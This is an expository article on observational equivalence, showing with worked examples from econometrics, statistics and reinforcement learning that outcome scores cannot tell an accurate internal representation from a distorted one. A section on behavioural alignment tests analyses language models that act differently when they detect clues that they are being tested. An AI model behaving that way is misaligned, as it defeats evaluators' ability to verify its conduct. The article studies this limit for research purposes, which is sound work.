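# Observational equivalence of representations: why outcomes cannot tell an accurate model from a distorted one

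## What it means for two representations to match on outcomes

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it. For example, a pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for one corner of a maze, and a list of numbers in a program may stand for a photograph. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe how biological and artificial systems use representations to categorise, reason, plan and navigate. Two different representations are observationally equivalent when the systems that use them produce the same recorded results. This can happen even when one representation is accurate and the other is wrong.

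Matching on outcomes matters because most training and testing relies on results. A teacher marks answers, an engineer adjusts a program until its errors shrink, and natural selection works through survival and offspring. These are all examples of outcome-based selection, which is any procedure that ranks candidates only by their outcomes. Such a procedure gives no reason to prefer an accurate representation to a distorted one with the same outcomes. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that object-recognition models with better scores often agree less well with human judgments. This is only a hint that better performance may not bring a more accurate representation, because human judgments are not always accurate.

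### From world state to outcome

The world is in some state *w*. A representation function *r* (some writers call it a mediation function) maps that state to an internal state *r*(*w*). A read-out *π* then maps the internal state to an action or a prediction, and the action meets the world and yields an outcome, which is whatever someone or something records and scores: a reward, a prediction error, a label, a payoff. In one line:

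*w* → *r*(*w*) → *π*(*r*(*w*)) → outcome

Outcomes can only be used to evaluate *r* and *π* together. The outcome depends on the world and the action, and the action depends only on the composition of the two maps, so if *r* changes and *π* changes to keep the composition the same, every outcome stays the same. For example, a thermostat whose sensor gives low readings in hot rooms and high readings in cold ones still heats a house correctly if its switch is wired to turn the heat on at high readings.

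Outcomes are available only from some situations, actions and measurements, which together make up the regime. Two pairs, each made up of a representation function and a read-out, are observationally equivalent in a regime if they give the same distribution of outcomes throughout it. The equivalence class of a pair is the set of all pairs equivalent to it in that regime. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, use the same construction to judge whether a reconstructed text or protein is good enough. They treat two objects as equivalent when every observation in a given family gives the same result for both. Adding observations can split a class but never merge two, and if the observations distinguish every object, each class has a single member.

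### Four states and fifteen groupings

*When Does Less Information Pay* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) completely enumerates a very small world that illustrates all of this. The dispute over whether evolution favours true perception prompted the work. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can check the figures used here by hand.

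The world has four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The representation function sorts them into categories, the read-out gives each category the answer 0 or 1, and the task is to report the left bit. The score is the share of states that get a correct answer. There are 15 ways to group the four states, and each grouping has a four-digit code with one digit per state, in the order above. States in the same category share a digit. For example, 0011 groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, while 0012 groups 00 with 01 but keeps 10 and 11 separate. The table gives the best score any read-out can achieve with each grouping.

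| Groupings | Information kept (bits) | Left bit | Right bit | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111 | 0.81 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0101 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0012, 0122 | 1.5 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0102, 0121 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0112, 0120 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0123 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

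Four groupings allow a perfect score on the left bit: 0011, 0012, 0122 and 0123. Exactly one read-out achieves it for each, so the perfect scorers form an equivalence class of four pairs of grouping and read-out. Their left-bit scores are identical, even though they range from a learner that knows nothing about the right bit to one that knows the state exactly. Keeping more information does not guarantee a higher score either. The grouping 0102 keeps half a bit more than 0011 but scores at most 3/4, because it merges 00 with 10, which have different left bits.

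Now suppose the task is to report the right bit. The same four groupings allow scores of up to 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, so only 0012 and 0122 still tie, and only if the examiner records just the total. The learner with 0012 must make its mistake in state 00 or 01, and the learner with 0122 must make its mistake in state 10 or 11. A state-by-state record would separate them, so the regime includes what the examiner records as well as what the examiner asks.

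### Re-encoding, omission and distortion

Only some differences between equivalent representations matter. A re-encoding, which is a reversible change in how the same information is written down, is harmless for every question as long as the read-out is changed to match. For example, swapping the names of the two categories in 0011 and also swapping the read-out's answers changes nothing about the learner's grasp of the world. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues number categories by order of appearance so that a renamed grouping does not count as a new one.

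Omitting information is harmless only for some questions. The grouping 0011 leaves out the right bit, which does no harm if the question is only about the left bit.

A distorted representation merges, invents or misorders distinctions on which some question depends, and so gives a false answer to it. For example, 0011 merges a distinction that matters once someone asks for the right-hand bit, because the learner has to give the same answer in 00 and 01, and one of those answers is false. Scoring can also miss an invented distinction. If a gambler sorts fair dice into lucky and unlucky ones but bets the same on both, the false belief has no effect on the payoffs.

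Whether a scrambled order counts as a distortion depends on whether the learner treats that order as correct when it answers other questions. Suppose a learner stores cold, warm and hot days as three internal levels in the order warm, cold, hot. It can still decide without error when to wear gloves. If it compares two days by comparing their levels, it will wrongly judge a cold day warmer than a warm one. But the shuffle is reversible, so a read-out built for comparisons could undo it, in which case the scrambled order is only a re-encoding.

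Accuracy is therefore always relative to a stated set of questions. An accurate representation preserves, up to re-encoding, the distinctions and relations on which those questions depend. For example, 0011 is accurate for the left bit alone but distorted for both bits together. Any representation is accurate for a short enough list of questions, so the list has to be chosen first, and it can include questions that were never scored in training. Problems arise when people care about questions that the regime doesn't cover.

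### A state the regime leaves out

Suppose the task is to report the left bit, and state 11 never occurs during training. The grouping 0010 puts states 00, 01 and 11 in one category and 10 in another. If the read-out gives 0 for the first category and 1 for the second, the learner is correct in all three states that occur and scores 100 percent. If all four states then occur equally often, the unchanged learner gives 0 in state 11, where the correct answer is 1, and its score falls to 75 percent.

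When state 11 is left out of training, any grouping that keeps 10 apart from both 00 and 01 can score perfectly on the remaining three states. Seven of the fifteen groupings do this: the original four, plus 0010, 0120 and 0121. These seven give nine perfect pairs of grouping and read-out, because 0012 and 0123 put 11 in a category of its own. Training never tests the answer for that category, so each of them allows two read-outs. When 11 appears, four of the nine pairs answer correctly and five do not. Removing one state has therefore more than doubled the equivalence class. Two of the five failures come from 0012 and 0123, which are accurate about the left bit but are paired with a read-out that is wrong for 11.

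### Identifiability, and where the idea comes from

Something is identifiable if the available observations fix it uniquely, or up to a stated re-encoding. The term comes from econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, and Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explained it with a market. Observers record only price *p* and quantity *q*. Behind the record stand two equations,

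demand: *q* + *αp* + *ε* = *u*

supply: *q* + *γp* + *η* = *v*

in which *u* and *v* are random shifts that nobody sees. Add two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and the result is

*q* + ((2*α* + *γ*)/3)*p* + (2*ε* + *η*)/3 = (2*u* + *v*)/3

which has the same form as the demand equation and holds for every data point, with the wrong slope. Koopmans imagined a prankster who passes this mixture off as the demand equation. As long as the slopes keep the signs that economists expect, and nobody assumes anything further about the hidden shifts, no quantity of data exposes the fraud. What does help is outside knowledge. If rainfall affects supply and has no place in the demand equation, any mixture of the two would bring rainfall into demand, where it does not belong, and the true demand equation becomes identifiable. (The supply equation remains as obscure as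 before.)

*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) extended the definition beyond economics. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables, and a model identifies a feature of a structure if that feature is the same in every equivalent structure the model allows. A feature can therefore be identified even when the whole structure is not. In the four-state world, perfect left-bit scores identify that the representation separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11, because all four candidates do this, but not whether it separates 00 from 01. The definition assumes that the distribution is known exactly, as if from an infinite sample, so more data of the same kind will not fix a failure of identification.

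A representation can be the only one that fits the outcomes and still be false. Koopmans and Reiersol therefore warned researchers against choosing assumptions because they make a result identifiable. In the small world, if we leave out state 11 again and assume that the learner has exactly two categories, one of which holds a single state, only 0010 fits a perfect record. The assumption makes the representation identifiable, but if the learner really uses 0011, the identified representation is wrong. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) also point out in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* that a correctly identified model is unique but need not match the underlying structure.

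Koopmans argued that when two candidates predict equally well, nobody needs to know the structure as long as it stays as it was during the period of observation. Knowing it becomes necessary when something changes, as when a government alters the tax rate and wants to predict the effects. *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent's 1975 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1976) gave the problem its best-known economic form, and Sargent went through the argument again in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*. In one model, output depends on past money supply and past output. In a rival model, only unexpected changes in money matter. But while the central bank follows a fixed rule, the best forecast of money is itself a fixed weighted sum of past money and past output. Substituting that forecast into the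 rival model turns it into the first, with exactly the same error in every period. The two models still lead to very different policy advice, because in the first a bank can steady the economy by adjusting money in response to past output, while in the second no predictable rule of this kind does better than any other.

Data from a single policy regime cannot distinguish the two models, so Salih Neftci and Sargent looked for a change of regime and found one, dated to 1965, in American money and output figures. The first model's equation failed a test of stability across the break (significance level 0.002), while the rival's narrowly passed at the usual 5 percent threshold (0.062). Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems fair. Engineers and biologists face the same problem with systems they can probe only from outside. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970)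 posed the question of how far measurements of input and output give insight into internal structure, which is nearly the form the problem takes for a learner.

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination and associate it mainly with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two versions. On the holist version, a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions to give up. On the contrastive version, which is the one that bears on representations, evidence that supports one theory may support a different theory just as well. Magnus (2010) discusses a counterpart to re-encoding, the "identical rivals" response, according to which the two theories may be one theory in two formulations. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that agree on the data at hand from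 theories that agree on everything observable, a much stronger condition. In the terms used here, that is the difference between a narrow regime and the widest possible one. The best-known reply to the underdetermination thesis is Laudan and Leplin's *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They argued that what counts as observable changes with instruments and background knowledge, so theories that are equivalent today may not remain so, and that evidence can support a theory without being among its consequences. The first point also applies to learners, since a regime can widen, as it does when state 11 appears. The second helps much less, because a selection procedure that receives only scores has no indirect evidence to use, as a scientist would.

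## Why no score computed from outcomes can tell them apart

One short proof covers every kind of outcome-based selection. Treat a rule as anything that takes in a record of outcomes *D* and passes or fails the candidate that produced it, if need be by tossing a coin of its own. If a candidate's outcomes follow the distribution *P*, then

Pr(rule passes the candidate) = Σ *P*(*D*) × Pr(rule passes *D*)

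where the sum runs over all possible records. The representation function and the read-out affect this sum only through *P*. Two observationally equivalent candidates have the same *P*, so every rule passes them with the same probability, however clever the rule is.

The proof also applies to ranking the candidates against each other. If they are tested on separate samples, one may score higher by chance, but each is equally likely to. Candidates that give the same answer in every situation tie exactly when they are tested on the same situations.

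*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves the counterpart of Koopmans and Reiersol's condition for programs that learn from labelled examples. It shows that a program's answers identify a property of its representation exactly when all admissible pairs that give those answers share the property.

### As a test between two hypotheses

Suppose an examiner sees one learner's outcomes and has to decide whether the learner's representation is accurate or distorted. If the two possibilities are observationally equivalent, the examiner will answer "distorted" with the same probability *s* in both cases, whatever rule they use. They therefore misjudge an accurate learner with probability *s* and a distorted one with probability 1 − *s*. These error probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. If both possibilities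 are equally likely at the start, the examiner is right half the time.

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the general formula. The smallest achievable sum of the two error probabilities is 1 − TV, where TV (total variation distance) is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Equivalent candidates have a TV of 0, so this sum cannot be less than 1.

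Letting the examiner decline to answer helps very little. Suppose that, whichever learner it faces, the rule gives a wrong answer with probability at most *α* and no answer with probability at most *β*. It must answer "accurate" for the accurate learner with probability at least 1 − *α* − *β*. It gives that answer equally often for the distorted learner, where it is wrong, so 1 − *α* − *β* is at most *α*, and therefore 2*α* + *β* is at least 1. An examiner who gives wrong answers at most 5 percent of the time must decline to answer at least 90 percent of the time. *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) proves that no valid observer exists below this threshold. The result also covers observers that choose their own experiments, provided the two hypotheses produce identical records under every choice.

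### As a Bayesian update

A Bayesian learner starts with odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis made the data:

Pr(accurate | *D*) / Pr(distorted | *D*) = [Pr(*D* | accurate) / Pr(*D* | distorted)] × [Pr(accurate) / Pr(distorted)]

If two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, their likelihood ratio is 1 for every record that can occur, so a learner that starts at odds of 3 to 1 between them is still at 3 to 1 after a million observations.

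*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves this for environments in which the next observation can depend on the whole history through a finite memory. The paper describes a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. One model predicts that lateness persists into the next period, and another predicts that it doesn't. The planner's records include many late deliveries on the route but no shipments sent in the period right after one, so both models fit every record equally well. The planner's belief that lateness persists may be false, but avoiding the route keeps the planner from finding out.

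A learner can visit every state and still learn nothing about which model is correct, so poor coverage does not explain the problem. In a second example, a maze allows two actions, wait and run. In one model, the maze stores the first observation, left or right, and running reveals it again. In the other, every observation is a fair coin toss. A learner that always waits sees fair coin tosses under both models. It enters each of the first model's two memory states with probability 1/2, but the odds it assigns to the two models never change. If it waited once, saw "left", then ran and saw "right", it could rule out the memory model, because that sequence has probability 0 under the memory model and 1/4 under the other.

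Murjani and Patel checked both results in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. They also simulated four small environments with ten random seeds each, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was exactly zero in every run. The theorem guarantees this result, so the simulations mainly test the code. A more practical problem is that a learner cannot tell from a single run whether its odds have frozen or it is only learning slowly.

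### As a gradient

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss (a measure of error) would change if each internal setting changed slightly, then moves all the settings in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the composition of the representation function and the read-out. That composition stays the same along any smooth path through an equivalence class, so the slope of the loss along the path is zero.

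The four-state world gives a small example. Call the left bit *x*₁ and the right bit *x*₂, and let the task be to report *x*₁. The learner stores two numbers, *x*₁ and *θx*₂, and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*θx*₂. Its loss is the average of the squared error:

*L* = average of (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*θx*₂ − *x*₁)²

With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, the loss is zero for every *θ*. At *θ* = 1 the learner keeps all four states apart, and at *θ* = 0 it merges states that differ only in the right bit. The loss's slope with respect to *θ* is twice the average of error × *w*₂ × *x*₂, which is zero, so gradient descent leaves *θ* unchanged.

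Training can still affect accuracy. Gradient descent changes both the representation and the read-out as it lowers the loss, and which of the equally scoring solutions it reaches depends on the starting point and other sources of inductive bias. A penalty on large internal settings can also change *θ*, but that penalty isn't computed from outcomes.

Sevetlidis demonstrated the flat direction on real images, using a classifier trained on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles. He added a style label to the classifier's internal state and made the read-out ignore it. The predictions and loss stayed exactly the same, but a probe (a small classifier trained on the internal states) became better at identifying the style, with its accuracy rising from 66.7 to 100 percent.

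That change was made by hand, but ordinary training can produce similar gaps. Sevetlidis compared standard training with training through a narrow bottleneck on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird. Test accuracy was 87.7 percent with standard training and 88.3 percent with the bottleneck. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a representation uses, was 35.7 for the first model and 1.9 for the second. The models match only in overall performance, not on each answer, so they illustrate the point without proving it.

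### More data, larger models and longer searches

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish two candidates that give the same distribution for one record, because they also give the same distribution for any number of independent records. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the same point about further sampling under a fixed benchmark protocol.

A larger model doesn't help either if the information never reaches it. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) gives the example of an idealised one-eyed camera looking down a corridor, with no texture, motion or known sizes to indicate depth. Corridors of different depths can produce the same image, and even a network a thousand times larger has to give the same answer for all of them. In other cases, a larger model expands the class of representations with the same score, since it can usually express everything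 the smaller one could and more. It may also learn a better member of that class, but there is no way to tell from the scores.

A longer search cannot separate equivalent candidates, because it only finds candidates with better scores and equivalent candidates have the same score. Even the exhaustive search through the four-state world ended in a four-way tie on the left bit.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several image models on the same data, with a constraint that forced them to rely on different features. When answering questions about pictures, three models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. They conclude that validation on data like the training data cannot identify the model that will do best on other kinds of data unless someone adds an assumption, and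 that scaling up data and architectures will not supply the missing knowledge.

### When two candidates differ only slightly

Real candidate models probably differ somewhere in most cases, but the difference can be rare enough to go unseen over many trials. Suppose each trial independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of presenting a situation where two models differ. The chance that *n* trials include no such situation is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 100,000 trials. A 95 percent chance of meeting at least one takes about 300,000 trials, and a 99 percent chance takes about 460,000.

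Those figures assume that a single case where the models differ is enough to tell them apart, which is true if both face the same situations and someone compares their answers one by one. Telling them apart by total score takes far more trials. Suppose the accurate model is wrong 5 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the distortion, and the distorted model is wrong 5.001 percent of the time. If they run on separate samples, each needs about 2.6 billion trials before the accurate model has a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

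A standard formula explains the gap between these numbers. As Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recall, the number of samples needed to tell two distributions *p* and *q* apart is proportional to 1/*H*², up to a constant factor. Here *H* is the Hellinger distance, which can be written as

*H*² = Σ (√*p* − √*q*)²

summed over the possible outcomes. (Some authors put a factor of 1/2 in front.) If an outcome never occurs under one model and occurs once per 100,000 trials under the other, *H*² is about 1/100,000. For error rates of 5 and 5.001 percent it is only about 5 in 10 billion. Halving the difference doubles the required sample in the first case and quadruples it in the second. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the formula to unequal error levels, which matters if passing a distorted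 representation is worse than failing an accurate one.

Faulty records can erase a small difference between the two models. If something can alter one record in 100,000, it can alter exactly the records in which the models differ, and the examiner can again do no better than guess at random.

Situations can also be rare because of how a learner acts. Murjani and Patel built pairs of models that differ only at the far end of a corridor, where the learner must take one particular action. A learner choosing at random between two actions does everything required with probability of about 2⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the number of rooms in the corridor. With seventeen rooms, that probability would be below one in 100,000. After five runs, the odds between the two models typically reached about 32 to 1 in a two-room corridor but stayed close to even in an eight-room one.

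### Patient records and a missing confounder

Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, proves a version of the impossibility result for medical statistics. Analysts often compress thousands of facts about each patient (*W*) into a short representation before estimating a treatment's effect. To estimate it correctly, they need a representation that preserves the relevant information about confounders, which are characteristics that influence both who receives the treatment and how they fare. But the usual training method scores a representation by how well a program can reconstruct *W* from it.

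Cao calls a training objective covariate-only if its value depends only on the distribution of *W*. Reconstruction scores are one example. The theorem takes any representation that loses some information about *W* and constructs three possible worlds with the same distribution of *W*:

- In one world the representation is sufficient, because the lost information plays no further part in treatment, intermediate steps or outcomes.
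- In another it gives the wrong average result under treatment.
- In the remaining one it gives the wrong answer about how much of the treatment's effect runs through an intermediate step, such as early weight loss.

Every covariate-only objective has the same value in all three worlds, so no rule that selects by that value can distinguish a sufficient representation from an insufficient one. The logic is the same as before, except that here the candidate stays the same and the world changes. The theorem assumes that *W* contains what is needed to identify the effects and that every treatment is possible for every kind of patient, so gaps in the records don't cause the failure. Only representations that keep all of *W* avoid this problem, and they don't compress anything.

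A representation can reconstruct the data almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong estimate of an effect. In Cao's linear model, dropping one variable raises the smallest possible reconstruction error by exactly that variable's variance, which can be arbitrarily small while the error in the estimated effect is arbitrarily large. For example, a rare diagnosis has little variance, but dropping it can distort the estimated effect of a treatment if the diagnosis strongly affects both treatment and recovery.

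Cao trained one representation on simulated patient records that included a diagnosis code carried by 10 percent of patients. When the code had no influence on treatment or outcome, 95 percent confidence intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value in 95 percent of runs with 3,000 patients. When the code had a moderately strong influence, the intervals contained the true value in 1.5 percent of runs. The representation and the distribution of *W* were the same in both cases. A diagnostic that also used data on treatment and outcomes detected the problem in every run, so the theorem rules out only objectives limited to *W*.

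### Behavioural tests with finite support

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the argument to tests of whether a language model follows the norms its developers intended. In his framework, a hypothesis about the model specifies how it acts after every possible history of interaction, given whatever clues it has about whether someone is testing it. The theorem has three assumptions:

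1. The examiner observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on clues about the test.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on every history in the test and diverge somewhere outside it.

No test confined to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro proves this by writing the probability of each test history as a product of the probabilities of the examiner's moves and the model's responses, averaged over the clues the model may receive. Both hypotheses give the same responses throughout, so they give the same distribution of test results, and no decision rule does better than chance.

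The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which states that two hypotheses match on the test. The practical question is therefore whether such a pair exists for a given model and test. Santos-Grueiro argues that finite testing allows one unless something else fixes behaviour outside the test, and he presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. He also derives a bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use, which shrinks to zero if the model has no information about which of the two it is in.

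### Overfitting, Goodhart's law and induction

Observational equivalence differs from overfitting, although both allow a flawed model to earn an excellent training score. A model overfits when it picks up accidents of its training sample and then does worse on fresh data from the same source. Larger samples usually reduce overfitting, but equivalent models still tie on fresh data and would tie even on an infinite sample. In Cao's simulations, extra data made the conclusions worse. With the moderately strong confounder, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 37.5 percent at 1,000 patients to 1.5 percent at 3,000, because the bias stayed about the same while the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

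Goodhart's law is more closely related. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and Santos-Grueiro cites work in this tradition as a forerunner of his own. In both cases, a high score doesn't guarantee what people wanted. But Goodhart's law concerns what happens under pressure to raise the score, as when a student crams for an exam or a program finds a loophole. A distorted representation gets the same score as an accurate one in its equivalence class. This tie exists before anyone optimises anything and even if every mark is correct, so reducing the pressure on the score, which might help with Goodhart's law, would not break it.

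The objection from induction is stronger. Philosophers have long pointed out that no finite set of observations guarantees what will happen next. When two candidates differ only in situations outside the regime, as when state 11 never occurs in training, choosing between them is an inductive problem that requires an assumption from outside the data. But some equivalences don't depend on what happens next. Learners with the groupings 0011 and 0123 can both report the left bit correctly forever and still differ in what they represent.

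General scepticism also applies equally to every prediction, so it gives no reason to trust one test more than another. Observational equivalence is a claim about particular candidates in a particular regime, and it can be false. For two fully specified models of the kind Murjani and Patel study, a finite calculation can settle whether a given way of acting will ever separate them. In their freight planner example, sending a shipment down the avoided route just after a late delivery would be enough to separate the models, even with the problem of induction unsolved.

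## How different representations can match across a whole task

The freight planner's two models stayed tied because the planner never sent a shipment right after a late delivery. Two representations can also tie when a learner has seen every state and tried every action. The two may hold the same information in different forms, which is harmless for every question. Alternatively, one may merge states whose differences don't affect the task's score, or the learner may combine a false belief with a valuation that cancels its effect, and either of these can cause errors on other questions.

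### Re-encoding

Take a representation function *r*, a read-out *π*, and any reversible map *g* on the internal states. Replace *r* by *r* followed by *g*, and let the new read-out undo *g* before it applies *π*. Then

*π*(*g*⁻¹(*g*(*r*(*w*)))) = *π*(*r*(*w*))

The actions stay the same in every state, so the outcomes match in every regime that doesn't score the internal states themselves.

The same holds for a learner whose internal state changes over time. In a linear system, the internal state *x* is a list of numbers, *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and a prime marks the next time step:

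*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*, *y* = *Cx*

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the input affects it, and *C* is the read-out. Now let the learner store *z* = *Tx*, where *T* is any invertible matrix. Substitution gives

*z*′ = *TAT*⁻¹*z* + *TBu*, *y* = *CT*⁻¹*z*

In the first system, an input affects the output *k* steps later through the product *CA*ᵏ⁻¹*B*. In the second, the product is *CT*⁻¹(*TAT*⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹*TB*. Each *T*⁻¹ cancels the *T* next to it, so the two products are equal. If the two systems start in matching states, the same inputs therefore produce the same outputs at every step.

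For example, suppose a learner predicts the reading of a thermometer in the first of two adjoining rooms. It stores both temperatures, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in degrees above the outdoor temperature. At each step a room keeps 0.8 of its own warmth and gains 0.1 of its neighbour's, and a heater adds *u* to the first room:

*x*₁′ = 0.8*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + *u*, *x*₂′ = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂

Another learner stores the sum of the temperatures, *s*, and their difference, *d*:

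*s*′ = 0.9*s* + *u*, *d*′ = 0.7*d* + *u*

It predicts a reading of (*s* + *d*)/2. After one unit of heat in a cold house, both learners predict readings of 1, 0.8 and 0.65 over the next three steps.

This difference is harmless, because anyone can recover the two temperatures from *s* and *d*. No outcome can expose it, although someone who looked inside the learners would find different numbers. An engineer who mistook *s* for the temperature of the first room would read 0.9 at the second step instead of 0.8, but that would be the engineer's error and not the learner's. (Some training conditions also restrict *g*, for example to linear maps.)

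### Numbers that never reach the output

Now give the second learner a third number, *h*, for the pressure in the boiler:

*h*′ = *ah* + *u*

The predicted reading is still (*s* + *d*)/2, and *h* has no influence on *s* or *d*. Engineers call such a component a hidden or unobservable mode. Suppose the true value of *a* is 0.5, so the pressure halves at each step once the heater is off. A learner with *a* = 1.1 predicts that the pressure will rise by 10 percent per step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, but it still predicts the thermometer readings perfectly.

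The two versions of the boiler are not re-encodings of each other, because no change of coordinates *T* turns one into the other. A change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues of *A*, which are the rates at which the independent parts of a system grow or decay. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one version and 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 in the other.

A standard test for hidden modes uses the rows *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on, one for each internal number. If these rows are not linearly independent, some part of the state never affects the output. For the learner with the boiler, the rows are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.45, 0.35, 0) and (0.405, 0.245, 0). The zeros in the last position show that no reading depends on *h*. But the test requires *A* and *C*, which an examiner who sees only the readings doesn't have.

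Sevetlidis uses the same construction for classifiers. Adding something that the read-out does not use can make a representation less compressed, or make it sensitive to changes in the input that did not affect it before, without changing any prediction.

An error in a hidden quantity does no harm until someone needs to know that quantity. In the house, a pressure gauge would expose the false value of *a* within two steps. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, works out how many such extra measurements a task requires. In his example, two agents each estimate when an object will reach a hand-off point, and they can check only the difference between their estimates. If both estimates are ten minutes late, the difference is unchanged. The agents can still act at the same time as each other, but they will both miss the object if they have to be there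 when it arrives.

Mastrogiovanni proves that the first task needs no extra measurement and the second needs exactly one. In general, a task needs at least one extra measurement for each independent way the representations can vary that affects the task but that the comparison cannot detect. This bound holds for small changes in smooth systems, and the examples are worked out on paper, not with robots.

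### Merging and value equivalence

The grouping 0011 merges states, but in tasks that unfold over time, a learner can also merge different futures. The best-developed theory of this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

A model here consists of the expected reward for each action in each state and the probabilities of the states that may follow. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To work out how good a policy is, a planning program starts with a function *v* that gives each state a provisional value, then improves it with the Bellman update:

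new *v*(*s*) = average of [reward + *γ* × *v*(next state)]

The average is over the actions the policy may choose and the next states the model predicts. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

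Suppose a van driver takes a shortcut that leads to the depot (value 10), the ring road (value 5) or a traffic jam (value 0), with true probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average value is 5. A model in which the van always reaches the ring road also gives an average of 5, as does one in which it reaches the depot half the time and the jam the other half. The table shows how the set of admissible models depends on which functions a model has to get right.

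| Functions the model must get right | Admissible probabilities for depot, ring road and jam |
|---|---|
| None | Any three that add up to 1 |
| The values 10, 5 and 0 | *t*, 1 − 2*t*, *t*, for any *t* from 0 to 0.5 |
| These values, plus a function worth 1 at the depot and 0 elsewhere | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of admissible models can only grow as the sets of policies and functions shrink. If those sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model is admissible.

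They also limit how many dimensions of freedom remain when the rewards are known. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the admissible transition probabilities have at most

|*S*| × (|*S*||*A*| − *mk*)

dimensions. With ten states and two actions, the probabilities have 180 dimensions before anyone imposes any conditions. Two policies and five functions reduce the limit to 100, and two policies and ten functions reduce it to zero, which leaves only the true model. With one policy, the limit never falls below 100 however many functions there are, because a single policy cannot reveal the separate effects of both actions.

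Designers often want this merging. Some programs store one value for a whole cluster of states, so two models that give the same probabilities of moving between clusters are interchangeable in those programs. A model too small to capture everything may do better if it captures only what affects the values. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict state transitions as accurately as possible. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was low.

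### Which merged models are safe to plan with

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the condition. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives the right long-run value for each policy in the set, even if it gets the one-step update wrong for other functions. Many such models may remain even when the set contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that any policy optimal in one of these remaining models is also optimal in the real environment.

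These models may differ in anything that doesn't affect the values. If clouds drift across the background of a video game, a model in which they drift in the opposite direction can still produce perfect play.

The guarantee requires the model to give the right value for every deterministic policy. If the set leaves one out, that policy may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it. The guarantee also covers only average reward. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions. Always taking the safe action has a total return of zero. Always taking the risky one has a return spread evenly between −2 and 2, so it also averages zero. A model in which both actions always return zero is properly value equivalent, because every policy averages zero in both the model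 and the world. A learner that dislikes variation should choose the safe action, but it can't distinguish the two actions using this model.

Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence is enough in general only for learners that rank policies by their average return. A model that matches the whole distribution of returns for every policy is enough for learners with any attitude to risk. In the van example, a driver with a strict deadline would want to know about the 30 percent chance of a jam, which is missing from the model that always predicts the ring road.

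Merging is therefore harmless as long as no current or future question depends on the merged differences. A new reward, a policy outside the original set, or a learner whose objective depends on more than the average can expose the merging.

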